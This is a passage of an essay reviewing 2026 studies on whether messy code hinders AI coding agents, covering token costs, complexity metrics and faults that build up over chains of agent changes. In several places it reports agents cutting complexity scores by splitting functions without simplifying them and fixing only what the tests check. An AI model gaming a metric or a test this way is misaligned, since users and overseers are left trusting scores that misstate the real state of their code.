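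In Parnas's alternative, only one module depends on how the program stores the text. The others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line five. A programmer can therefore change how the text is stored by editing only that module. Parnas called this "information hiding". In the conventional design, understanding the output module required knowing something about three of the others. Parnas judged that people could study his alternative one module at a time, though he admitted that this was subjective. The program was also small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two.

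He also pointed out that the two designs could produce identical programs once assembled for the machine. The boundaries between modules would then matter only to whoever has to understand or change the program.

Local reasoning fails when other parts rely on behavior the interface doesn't specify, such as response time. It also offers little help with the features Goedecke describes that affect the whole system. Somebody also has to know where the boundaries are and respect them. The compiler Naur described had a good structure, but its later maintainers buried that structure under patches.

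### Knowledge spread over a team

Dividing a system into modules allows a team to understand it even when no member understands all of it. In *Computers can be understood*, the software engineer nelhage grants that no one understands every layer of a modern web application, from the transistors up, but argues that an engineer can understand any particular layer as deeply as the job requires.

A system that no single person fully understands is different from a system with a part that nobody understands. Suppose Ana knows the payroll program's tax rules, Ben knows its pensions and Chloe knows its bank payments. None of them understands the whole program, but they can answer most questions by talking to one another. If Ben leaves and nobody replaces him, Ana and Chloe won't be able to explain the pension code, even together.

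Teams often depended on very few people. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed staff from 17 large projects and found that a "thin spread of application domain knowledge" affected productivity and quality. C2 Wiki's notes on the paper quote it as saying that many projects had one or two people, usually senior engineers, who took prime responsibility. Goedecke writes that at least one engineer in a healthy team will know the answer to a question offhand, but that reorganisations often destroy that knowledge. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) reports that Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI, and that the company is now trying to hire back senior engineers.

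A team can also understand every part of a system without understanding how the parts interact. Three parts form three pairs, but 50 parts form 1,225, and nobody may know how a given pair interacts. Engineers were already experimenting on such systems well before AI wrote much code. In a follow-up essay, nelhage quotes Adrienne Porter Felt, a manager on Google's Chrome browser, who wrote in 2019 that since developers don't know how software works, "we measure it and experiment on it", as if studying nature.

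Even before AI, then, large systems had parts that nobody understood, but AI could make such parts the normal result of writing new code. In *Epistemological Debt*, Ginac (2026) uses the title term for the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. In Naur's cases, people formed a theory of the program and took it with them when they left, but if an engineer accepts an agent's code without working out why it is right, nobody forms that theory. According to Willison, the security company StrongDM made it a principle that people neither write nor read the code.

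Reviewing every change may not be enough to prevent this. Ginac imagines an engineer who designed a check that stops a payment system from charging customers twice. Over six months she approves a series of AI-generated changes that all pass their tests, and then customers start seeing duplicate charges. She looks at her check first and finds that it still works. Her theory of the system is detailed but out of date. One of the changes gives every repeated payment attempt a new identification number, so the check treats each attempt as a new payment.

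The story is an illustration, and Ginac offers a framework rather than measurements. The paper does cite an experiment in which developers who used AI understood less of a library they were learning. Its most useful point is that Naur's remedy, writing the program afresh, can fail when an agent does the writing. Rewriting helped because the new team built a theory of the program as it wrote. An agent can regenerate the payroll program without anybody learning anything, which leaves the company still without a theory.

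Agents can also make neglected code easier to understand. Goedecke thinks language models make it harder to build a detailed theory of the code but quicker to build a partial one. Whoever inherits Ben's pension code could ask an agent to trace one employee's contributions through it. The effect on a team's understanding will depend partly on whether its members ask agents questions or only have them make changes.

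### Can an agent hold the theory?

If agents could hold the theory themselves, it might matter less that people don't. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, says that on Naur's view agents can't, because a model doesn't learn from a working session, leaving the programmer to hold the theory. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, disagrees, arguing that agents make working changes to codebases and that their logs show them forming, testing and revising hypotheses about how a system works.

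Naur tied theories to human beings, but his argument doesn't show that only humans can have them. He argued that no set of rules could capture the resemblances a programmer sees, which he compared to the resemblances between faces. Neural networks now recognise faces without anybody writing down the criteria, so his argument counts much more against documents than against models. By Ryle's standard, an agent that changes a program well, explains the change and answers questions about it has at least part of a theory during the session.

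An AI agent is most likely to lack an understanding of how the system connects to the outside world. *Correctness, confidence, and context* cites the researchers Steghöfer and Borg, who hold that the code will never contain the domain knowledge and design reasons behind it. An agent that reads only the code can't learn these, but a company could also give it old emails and access to people who know them.

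Sapunov (2026), in *Theory of Code Space*, tested a simpler ability, mapping how a program's files depend on one another. Six models explored generated programs of 27 to 30 files, with 20 actions each, too few to open every file. They had to write down their map after every three actions. The best model reported about 60% of the real connections, and 78% of the connections it reported were correct. A simple script that started with the configuration files found just under half. One model lost track of components it had already found, while a smaller model from the same family kept its map stable. These results are preliminary and come from single runs, and newer models have since replaced all six.

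An agent loses even a good map when its session ends, unless it writes the map down. Burke's proposal draws on Donald Knuth's literate programming, which treats well-written prose as an effective way to convey a program's theory. The proposal keeps explanation, code and tests in one file, but Burke left experiments for later. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, argues that code can hold knowledge without anyone knowing it, and can also check that knowledge. In one of his examples, a radiotherapy program stores the measured output of a treatment machine alongside a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the output has drifted.

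Such tests preserve facts better than reasons. A payroll test can fail whenever somebody moves the cut-off from the 30th. If the bank stops requiring that date, the test will still fail when somebody changes it, and a new agent may restore the 30th to make the test pass.

In Naur's terms, an agent has to revive a dead program at the start of every session. It can do so in minutes, which removes much of his objection that revival is costly. He also objected that a revived theory will probably differ from the original, and an agent may form a slightly different one each time. Changes that didn't fit the compiler's structure made that structure useless in about ten years. If agents' changes fit as badly, the structure of a codebase that receives hundreds of them a week could become useless much sooner.

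## Does badly structured code hold AI back too?

If complexity hurts only human readers, as the cost view holds, AI agents should do equally well on messy and clean code. *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage* (Schmitt, Sarkar and Trivedi) calls the idea that clean code matters only to people the "prevailing take" on AI-assisted development. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) argues from the author's own experience that a complicated codebase slows down both humans and agents. Several experiments in 2026 tested the question by measuring whether agents' changes worked and how many tokens the agents used.

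### Smaller models break messy code more often

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor 5,000 Python programs, which means improving their structure without changing what they do. The programs were 60 to 120 lines long and were solutions to programming-contest problems. Each came with tests, and the researchers counted a refactoring as broken if any test failed.

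The researchers measured the quality of the original code with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 designed to reflect how hard code is for people to understand. A Python file loses points for 25 kinds of flaw, such as functions with too many branches or deeply nested conditions. Half the programs were "healthy", meaning they scored at least 9. The Swedish company CodeScene sells CodeHealth as part of its software and employs two of the paper's four authors.

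| Model | Broken refactorings, healthy code | Broken refactorings, unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% |
| GLM-4-32B | 40% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

The first five models, which are small enough to run on a university's own machines, all broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. For Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code the differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers tested them on only 1,000 programs to save money, so this doesn't show that messy code has no effect on stronger models. In relative terms, the break rate for healthy code was 17% lower with Sonnet and 27% lower with Claude Code, within the range of 15% to 31% for the smaller models. Claude Code's break rate was low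 partly because its changes were cautious. In most cases it renamed variables and tidied the layout, which left the score unchanged.

A more serious limitation is that the healthy and unhealthy programs solved different contest problems. People may write messier code when the problem is harder, and a model may also make more mistakes when the problem is harder. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of accidental complexity from those of essential complexity.

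### The same program in two versions

To avoid that problem, *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared clean and messy versions of the same software. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which makes the SonarQube analyser they used to measure cleanliness. They took six codebases of roughly 26,000 to 137,000 lines. Three were private, so the model can't have seen those in training. Agents made three clean codebases messier by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into larger ones, and they cleaned up the other three. Tests checked that both versions of each codebase behaved the same way.

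The researchers then wrote 33 programming tasks that described only what the software should do, so the agent had to find the right place to edit. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version of the code, for 660 runs in all. The researchers checked its work with automatic tests that it never saw. It passed 91.3% of them on the clean code and 92.1% on the messy code.

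Clean code did save some work. The agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens, which are mostly text it reads, and 8.5% fewer output tokens. It also went back to files it had already edited 34% less often, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as less uncertainty about its earlier edits. These are averages, and the results varied a lot. Across ten identical attempts at a task, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. Excluding six simple tasks that served as a check, the agent used fewer tokens with clean code on 16 tasks and more on 11.

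The savings came from tasks involving two or more modules, where clean code cut input tokens by 10.7% and repeat visits by half. On tasks inside the most tangled functions, it saved no tokens. Two examples suggest why. In a Java library called BCEL, the clean-up replaced two functions, each several hundred lines long, with short ones that each called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and one task took 35% fewer input tokens. In a job-launching program called Genie, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged. A task there took 8% more input tokens, because the agent had more places to read and no better guidance on where to look.

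The hidden tests behind the equal pass rates covered the requested feature, but the researchers didn't check whether the agent had broken something else. An agent that added a night-shift option correctly but broke the yearly tax report would have got full marks. Hidden dependencies cause this kind of regression, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether clean code prevents it.

### What messy code costs in tokens

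Token savings also appear in code review. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, 2026) had four agents review 465 sets of agent-written changes and a fifth agent fix the problems they reported. They repeated this with three models. For changes of the same size, each extra CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. Moving from a typical unhealthy score of 2.8 to a typical healthy score of 9.7 would correspond to 22% fewer tokens for Claude Sonnet 5 and 35% fewer for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

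The association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for file length. They suggest that bad structure produces long files, which cost more to read. A simpler possibility is that CodeHealth predicts cost because it picks out long files, so counting lines would work nearly as well. An earlier study they cite, by Wirdemann and colleagues, supports CodeHealth somewhat more. When models wrote tests, less healthy Java and C++ files took more input tokens even after an adjustment for length, but the link mostly disappeared in Python.

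Overly complex functions and conditions predicted how many tokens the fixing agent would use, but duplicated code did not, for any of the three models. That fits Seemann's suggestion that duplication may be less of a problem for models than for people. But an agent that overlooks the sixth copy of the overtime rate also uses fewer tokens, and the researchers didn't assess whether the reviews or fixes were correct.

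A clean-up is worthwhile only if it saves more tokens than it uses. If it uses as many tokens as ten ordinary tasks and then saves 7% on each later task, it breaks even after about 143 tasks. A busy team might complete that many in a week, but a program that changes twice a year would never reach that number. It is also uncertain whether an agent can do the clean-up with limited resources. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a trial in which a frontier coding agent, with CodeScene's feedback and a fixed budget, made only modest and uneven improvements across a range of codebases. It contrasts this with a report by Tornhill, who raised a 300,000-line codebase's score from 5.6 to a perfect 10, but with considerable engineering effort.

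### How to measure structural erosion

Agents could also avoid writing badly structured code in the first place. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested whether agents write simpler code when they receive measurements of its complexity as they work. Their main measure of structure was structural erosion, the share of a codebase's complexity found in its most complex functions. They adapted it from SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs.

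Each function gets a weight of *c*√*n*, where *c* is its cyclomatic complexity and *n* is its number of lines, leaving out blank lines and comments. Because of the square root, a function four times as long counts only twice as much. Erosion is then

*E* = (total weight of functions with *c* above 10) ÷ (total weight of all functions).

Consider a payroll program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity *c* | Lines *n* | Weight *c*√*n* |
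|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate pay | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Deduct pension | 6 | 25 | 30 |
| Print payslip | 5 | 16 | 20 |

Only the first function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.8.

An agent can lower this score to zero without simplifying anything, much as it can lower cyclomatic complexity. A complexity of 20 means the pay function makes 19 decisions. Suppose the agent divides it into four functions that make five, five, five and four decisions. Their complexities are 6, 6, 6 and 5, so no function in the program is above 10 and *E* = 0. The program still makes the same 19 decisions, and somebody who wants to change the overtime rule may now have to read four functions instead of one. Dividing the function can be worthwhile if each part has a clear job and a descriptive name, as in BCEL, but the score falls just as far if the parts are arbitrary.

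### Telling agents about complexity as they work

Whenever an agent changed code in the experiment, software measured the functions it had touched and could send it a message before its next turn. Chapados and colleagues compared five conditions:

- no message
- a general reminder to write readable, testable code and keep the tests passing
- the reminder plus a list of changed functions with a complexity above 6
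- the reminder plus a list of changed lines that the agent's own tests didn't run
- the reminder plus both lists

The reminder-only condition tests whether frequent reminders change an agent's behaviour even without any measurements. For Claude Haiku 5.5 on SlopCodeBench, the reminder alone cut erosion by 0.383, and adding the complexity list cut it by only another 0.045.

The other models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. All four worked on three benchmarks. In Commit0, they rebuilt 25 Python libraries from specifications. In SlopCodeBench, they built 35 programs and extended each over three to eight rounds. In SWE-EVO, they made 35 updates that took existing projects to their next release. The table shows average changes compared with the reminder alone, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

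| Benchmark | Erosion, complexity list | Correctness, complexity list | Correctness, both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | −0.112 | +1.0 points | +3.1 points (−0.1 to +6.3) |
| SlopCodeBench | −0.246 | +0.3 points | −1.7 points (−3.6 to +0.1) |
| SWE-EVO | −0.004 | +1.2 points | +2.7 points (−0.2 to +5.6) |

Erosion fell sharply on Commit0 and SlopCodeBench but hardly changed on SWE-EVO, where most of the final code existed before the agent started. On SlopCodeBench, erosion fell by between 0.43 and 0.69, to nearly zero, for three of the four models. The average drop was only 0.246 because it gives extra weight to the most precise estimate, which came from Haiku, and the reminder had already left Haiku with almost no erosion to remove.

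Correctness on hidden tests did not detectably improve on any of the three benchmarks. One analysis of SlopCodeBench suggests that agents given both lists did slightly worse. Their odds of passing a hidden test (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) were 18% lower, with a 95% interval from 4% to 30% lower. Agents given only the complexity list showed no such loss. On SWE-EVO, the share of updates on which agents passed every official test was 3.2 percentage points higher with both lists. The researchers examined many outcomes, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

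Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function with a single caller were part of that caller, to find out how much of the improvement came from splitting functions. On SlopCodeBench, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for the three models that had substantial erosion. Those models' programs did contain 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so the models also simplified some code. On Commit0, DeepSeek and GLM lowered their erosion scores, but their total branching barely changed.

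Splitting code into more functions can also move complexity into the connections between them. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 contest programs twice, once with CodeHealth and once without. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B and couldn't see the tests. With CodeHealth, it improved the CodeHealth score of 70% to 82% of programs, depending on the language, compared with 31% to 47% without. But the share of programs that still passed their tests fell by 2.3 to 8.6 percentage points, and the agent used three to five times as many tokens.

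Splitting functions made up 45% of the agent's refactoring steps in Java and 24% in Python when it had CodeHealth, compared with 6% and 5% without it. The new functions then had to pass each other values that had previously stayed inside a single function. In Java, cases of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. Access to CodeHealth still raised the overall share of programs that both improved and passed their tests. But it lowered that share for the least healthy programs, which most needed repair, because the agent broke more of them.

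### Are the codebases too small, or are the measures wrong?

Chapados and colleagues offer two reasons why simpler code was not more correct. First, many failures, such as a misread specification, occur in code that is already simple. Second, the benefit of simplicity should grow with the size of a codebase, and their benchmarks are far smaller than the systems they have in mind, which have millions of lines. They also say that pass rates on SlopCodeBench are close to their ceiling, but this is doubtful because agents with only the reminder passed 67% to 78% of the hidden tests there.

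Size is a plausible explanation, because a larger system has more parts that can affect one another. But Trivedi and Schmitt's codebases had up to 137,000 lines, and clean code didn't raise the pass rate there either. Clean code might still help at a million lines, or after hundreds of changes instead of one. Nobody can test the explanation, though, if people respond to each disappointing result by raising the size at which they expect a benefit.

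A simpler reading is that these measures track what people find difficult. Chapados and colleagues acknowledge that they took their ideas of clean code from people and don't know whether those ideas suit models. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) supports this reading. Across four benchmarks, frontier models failed at a second task more often when they built on an agent's code than when they built on a person's. Standard maintainability scores did not explain the difference well. The clearest sign of trouble was that the agent's code behaved in subtly different ways from the person's.

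Smaller models' break rates on unhealthy code show that they share some human difficulties. *Triage* (2026) proposes that frontier models have enough spare capacity to handle messy code, while cheaper models need clean code. If so, the measures track what is hard for any reader with limited capacity, and they become less useful as models improve. The results on correctness so far fit this idea better than the explanation based on size, although few tests have covered stronger models.

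Even if better models make cyclomatic complexity irrelevant, the links between parts of a system may still matter. Trivedi and Schmitt's token savings came from tasks that crossed module boundaries. *RepoClean* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, among the strongest models of autumn 2026, succeeded less often at removing obsolete code when the job involved more lines and more files. Before deleting anything, the agent had to check whether code elsewhere still relied on it. But longer jobs also bring more chances for error, so those links may not explain the whole decline.

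None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026 on the same maintenance task in clean and messy versions of a codebase. The nearest evidence comes from studies that rewrote code without changing its behaviour. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), such rewrites lowered agents' average success at security analysis from 32.8% to 20.4%, with Claude Opus 5 among the models tested. But rewritten code may be harder only because it is unfamiliar. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) attributes part of a similar drop on well-known open-source projects to models relying on cues they had seen in training.

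Agents also imitate messy code, which can do harm that tests of the current task don't detect. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) examined which existing patterns agents follow when they extend a program. Claude Opus 4.8 completed all 240 of its tasks and used the nearby pattern every time. GPT-6 Sol also completed 240, and used the nearby pattern in all 237 cases that the researchers could classify. The study didn't measure whether those patterns were good. But if the nearest payroll file contains its own copy of the overtime rate, an agent with this habit will probably add another copy and still pass every test.

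## Can AI agents keep changing a codebase without breaking it?

In most experiments on messy code, an agent makes only one change. In a company, each change becomes part of the code that the next agent reads. So whether agents can maintain a codebase for years depends partly on how often they break something and partly on what happens afterwards.

### How small risks add up

Dijkstra's formula for a program made of many parts also applies to a series of changes. If each change to a payroll program independently has probability *p* of leaving everything that already worked intact, the probability that *n* changes in a row all do so is *p*ⁿ. Over 100 changes, that probability is 37% if *p* = 0.99 and 90% if *p* = 0.999. A more careful agent only postpones the problem, because keeping the probability at 90% over 1,000 changes would require it to break something no more than about once in 9,500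 changes.

People and agents also repair faults, so the condition of the program depends on how long a fault lasts. Suppose each change adds 0.01 faults on average, and each existing fault has probability *r* of being repaired during any later change. The number of faults, *F*, levels off when repairs keep pace with new faults, which happens when *rF* = 0.01, or

*F* = 0.01/*r*.

If *r* is one in ten, the program contains 0.1 faults on average, so it usually has none. If *r* is one in a thousand, it contains ten on average. The agents introduce faults equally often in both cases, and the only difference is how soon somebody notices them.

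This formula assumes that a fault doesn't affect later work. If faults make later changes more likely to introduce new faults, the number of faults may never level off.

### The same task from two starting points

An agent may do worse on its third task than on its first simply because the third is harder. To rule this out, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, had agents do the same tasks from two starting points. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks once from the code the projects' developers had written up to then, and once from the code as their own earlier changes had left it, with the same instructions and hidden tests.

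Five coding systems were each tested with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On average, they completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, with a gap of 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because on the first task, where both starting points were identical, the difference was only 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

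When the researchers also required all tests from earlier tasks to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. The table divides the results by whether the agent's own code failed any of those tests before the agent began.

| Agent's own code at the start | Tasks | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
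| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. The small differences in the bottom row are within the margin of error. If the code failed an earlier test, agents almost never fixed the fault, which nobody had told them about. Part of the 14-point gap therefore comes from the scoring, which counts an old fault against every later task. But the faults also made agents worse at the new task.

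Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain. Two details weaken this conclusion. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the next session started without that feature rather than with a badly written version of it. The developers' column also shows that the cases where the agent's code passed were the easier ones. Poor structure might matter more on harder tasks, where agents seldom left passing code to build on.

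### How one mistake became two

One of the projects, unidiff, is a Python library that reads diffs, which are files listing the lines that differ between two versions of a text. The first task was to add a function that reads a diff from a string of text in memory as well as from a file. The developers wrapped the string so that it behaved like an open file. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used a standard command that splits text into lines but removes the characters marking the end of each line, and the hidden tests failed.

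The second task was to let people give a string directly to the library's main class. When the agent started from the developers' code, it wrapped the string as they had and passed. When it started from its own code, it read its earlier function, reused its line-splitting, and failed for the same reason.

The agent solved the second task when the surrounding code was correct, so the task was within its ability. It went wrong when it followed its own earlier code, even though that code was short and consistent. A complexity limit would not have caught the mistake, because a function that splits a string and passes on the result has a cyclomatic complexity of 1. Following the nearest existing pattern usually helps an agent fit in with a codebase, but here it led the agent to copy a fault.

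### Code that passes its tests but behaves differently

Even code that passes every earlier test can be a poor starting point for later changes. In CronTab, a schedule reader that is another SWE-Maintain project, the task was to make an old program work with Python 3, which had dropped the command "xrange". The developers added a definition that made the old name work throughout the file, while the agent replaced the name only in the function the task concerned. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one.

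By the third task, the program included newer code from the project's history that used the old name again. With the agent's fix in place, 8 of 10 tests failed, in code unrelated to the task. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the project's developers wrote the newer code knowing their own fix was in place. But the agent had solved only the part of the problem that the tests covered.

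*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* looked for such differences on a larger scale, using a method called CodeThread. The researchers took 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks. For each, they emptied the functions that the task concerned and had an agent write them again from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the existing tests. Then came the original task, usually a bug fix or a new feature, under three conditions:

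- A person wrote the underlying code and a person did the task. This is the project's real history, and served as a reference.
- A person wrote the underlying code and an agent did the task.
- An agent wrote the underlying code and an agent did the task.

The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of large changes to professional codebases. The individual figures are unreliable because the researchers ran each case only once. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on another benchmark was a difference of two tasks out of 16. When an agent succeeded with only one of the two versions of the code, it was the human-written version 64% of the time.

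To find out why, the researchers analysed 405 of these split results. Complexity measures explained little, but if the agent had changed how a function checked its input or handled errors, the odds that the human-written code was the successful one were 1.83 times as high.

In one C program, for example, the original function returned zero to signal to the calling code that an operation had failed. The agent's version searched the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on. In a Python project, the original function rejected a call with two lists, but the agent's version accepted it. A payroll function that used to reject negative hours might start treating them as zero. If no test covered negative hours, the existing tests would still pass, but a later feature that relied on the rejection would break.

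Changes like these explain only some of the failures. The researchers had a model examine 262 tasks that failed on agent-written code whose behaviour, structure or scope differed from the original. The model attributed 20.6% of the failures to that difference and 74.4% to unrelated causes, which the researchers did not identify.

SWE-Maintain found no disadvantage in agent code that passed its tests, while CodeThread usually found one. Project size may explain the difference. Half of SWE-Maintain's projects have fewer than 1,750 lines, so little other code can depend on how a function handles an unusual input. CodeThread also used older models, which may have been trained on the original versions of well-known projects.

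The two studies agree more closely about the cause, as both found more harm from what the agents' code did than from how tangled it was. Pan and colleagues also tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size, their complexity and how much other code depended on them. None predicted when a change that passed its tests would hinder the next task, but with only 36 such cases, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

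### Twenty requests in a row

Two or three steps are too few to show how faults build up, and neither study used the strongest models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation, in which the agent worked on the code left from the previous request. The agents could write and run their own tests, but nobody told them whether their earlier work was correct.

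Given one request at a time, the agents completed 95% on average. They completed just under 40% of whole chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. A constant 95% success rate over 20 requests would give a similar result, since 0.95²⁰ is about 36%. Most chains would therefore contain a mistake even if the agents didn't get worse as they went along.

In some chains, the agents recovered from earlier failures. When only the code left after the last request is judged, the agents completed 51% of the chains. Opus 5.5 completed 67% and GPT-6 Astra 53%.

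These results also give a rough estimate of *p*. In 22.9% of Opus 5.5's attempts, at least one request broke a test that had been passing. If the risk was the same for every request, it was about 1.3%, so *p* was about 0.987. At that rate, an agent would have a 27% chance of making 100 changes without breaking anything. Kimi K3, the worst model on this measure, broke a test in 42.8% of attempts. Under the same assumption, its risk was 2.8% per request, which would give it a 6% chance of making 100 changes without breaking anything.

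The rate fell by about half in four months. By the same calculation, it was 2.7% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 1.6% for Opus 5 in July, and 1.3% for Opus 5.5 in September. If it kept halving every four months, it would reach 0.1% about 15 months after Opus 5.5's release. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the last improvement was smaller than the one before.

Cuadron and Gupta also compared human-written code with agent-written code that had passed its hidden tests. Across eleven models, agents completed the next request only one percentage point less often on the agent-written code. Opus 5.5 completed 95.9% of requests on its own code and 96.5% on human-written code, while GPT-6 Astra did slightly better on its own code. This supports SWE-Maintain's result with stronger models.

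Unnoticed mistakes made much more difference. The table shows how often four of the models completed a request, depending on how many earlier requests were still failing.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

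Part of this decline occurs because mistakes cluster where the requests are hard. To account for that, the researchers also started agents from the developers' code and gave them the requests that had followed a mistake. The agents failed these requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often than when they built on their own code. Mistakes therefore do lead to more mistakes, and the simple formula for *F* is too optimistic.

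Agents also repair few of their own mistakes unprompted. Depending on the model, they fixed between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests during the next request. When the researchers told them only that verification had failed and let them try again, they fixed between 28% and 60%. Doing this after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, but it also raised the share of chains in which something broke along the way by 3 to 9 points.

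### Remembering earlier work did not help much

Agents that start each request in a new conversation may be at a disadvantage because they lose their earlier reasoning about the code. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) let agents keep a single session throughout. Ten agents built 73 software features, each in two to ten stages, with every stage extending the one before.

The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% and completed 49.3%. Most of the drop again comes from having to pass every stage, since an agent with an 83.6% chance of passing each one would complete about 52% of features of average length (3.6 stages). But the stages were not independent. Agents passed the next stage's new tests 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, compared with 22.6% after failing one. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the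 agent never noticed the earlier error.

The two experiments differ on how often agents damage things they were not asked to touch. Cuadron and Gupta used models to classify the failures in their chains, and such damage was the most common cause for all but one of the agents. Wang and colleagues found that agents had broken earlier behaviour in only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked. That figure leaves out features that failed for other reasons, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the difference is also consistent with the prediction view. An agent that extends one feature in one session has most of the relevant code in front of it, so it is less likely to break something it doesn't know about than an agent that receives twenty requests from different parts of a project's history, each in a new conversation.

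### When agents design the program themselves

In all of these experiments, people had designed the codebase before agents worked on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents start from nothing, so they had to build on their own designs. The benchmark has 36 programs, built over a total of 196 rounds, and specifies only each program's external behavior. One program is a code search tool that handles only Python in the first round, JavaScript and C++ as well in the second, and also Go, Rust and Java by the fifth. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the first version has to rewrite much of it later.

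None of the 15 models completed a program without failing at least one test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of rounds. This scoring is harsh because each round includes all the tests from earlier rounds, so one detail overlooked in the second round can make every later round fail. With the earlier rounds' tests excluded, GPT-5.5 passed every test in 28.1% of rounds.

Newer models have hardly improved on this. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 16.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 14.3% on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. This may be because agents have to infer unstated details from the specification, and being better at programming may not help much with guessing what somebody else wanted.

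The programs' structure got worse. Structural erosion rose in 77% of the sequences and averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. In one program, Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. It wrote nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options, when one shared helper function would have been enough.

Yet erosion barely predicted whether the next round would succeed. Its correlation with the next round's pass rate was −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The number of lines had a stronger correlation, −0.212, and also predicted the next round's cost much better than erosion did (0.502 versus 0.167). So agents had more trouble with long programs than with eroded ones, as in the studies of token use. However, the programs lasted only three to eight rounds, and bad structure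 may take longer than that to cause harm.

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that scores code partly on its structure. It has 21 small C++ projects, each with hidden tests and an automatic check of one aspect of the design. Across 23 combinations of model and setup, the average score was 36.2% and the best was 57.1% (12 of the 21 projects). The success rate was 53.5% on projects with a single change and 20.6% on those with several.

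One project required a function that adds two numbers, first for whole numbers and later for three other types. A single general definition would have covered all four types, but 17 of the 23 setups wrote a separate function for each. Their code added correctly but failed the design check.

The low scores are weaker evidence about design than they appear. Only 64 of the 483 attempts, or 13.3%, passed the tests and failed on design alone. Many more didn't work, and the researchers had not let the agents compile or run their code. It is also debatable whether the 17 setups made a mistake, since they could support a fifth type of number by adding one line. But a general solution can have benefits that nobody tests for at the time, as with CronTab, where the developers' definition covered code that did not yet exist.

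### Longer histories, larger systems and visible tests

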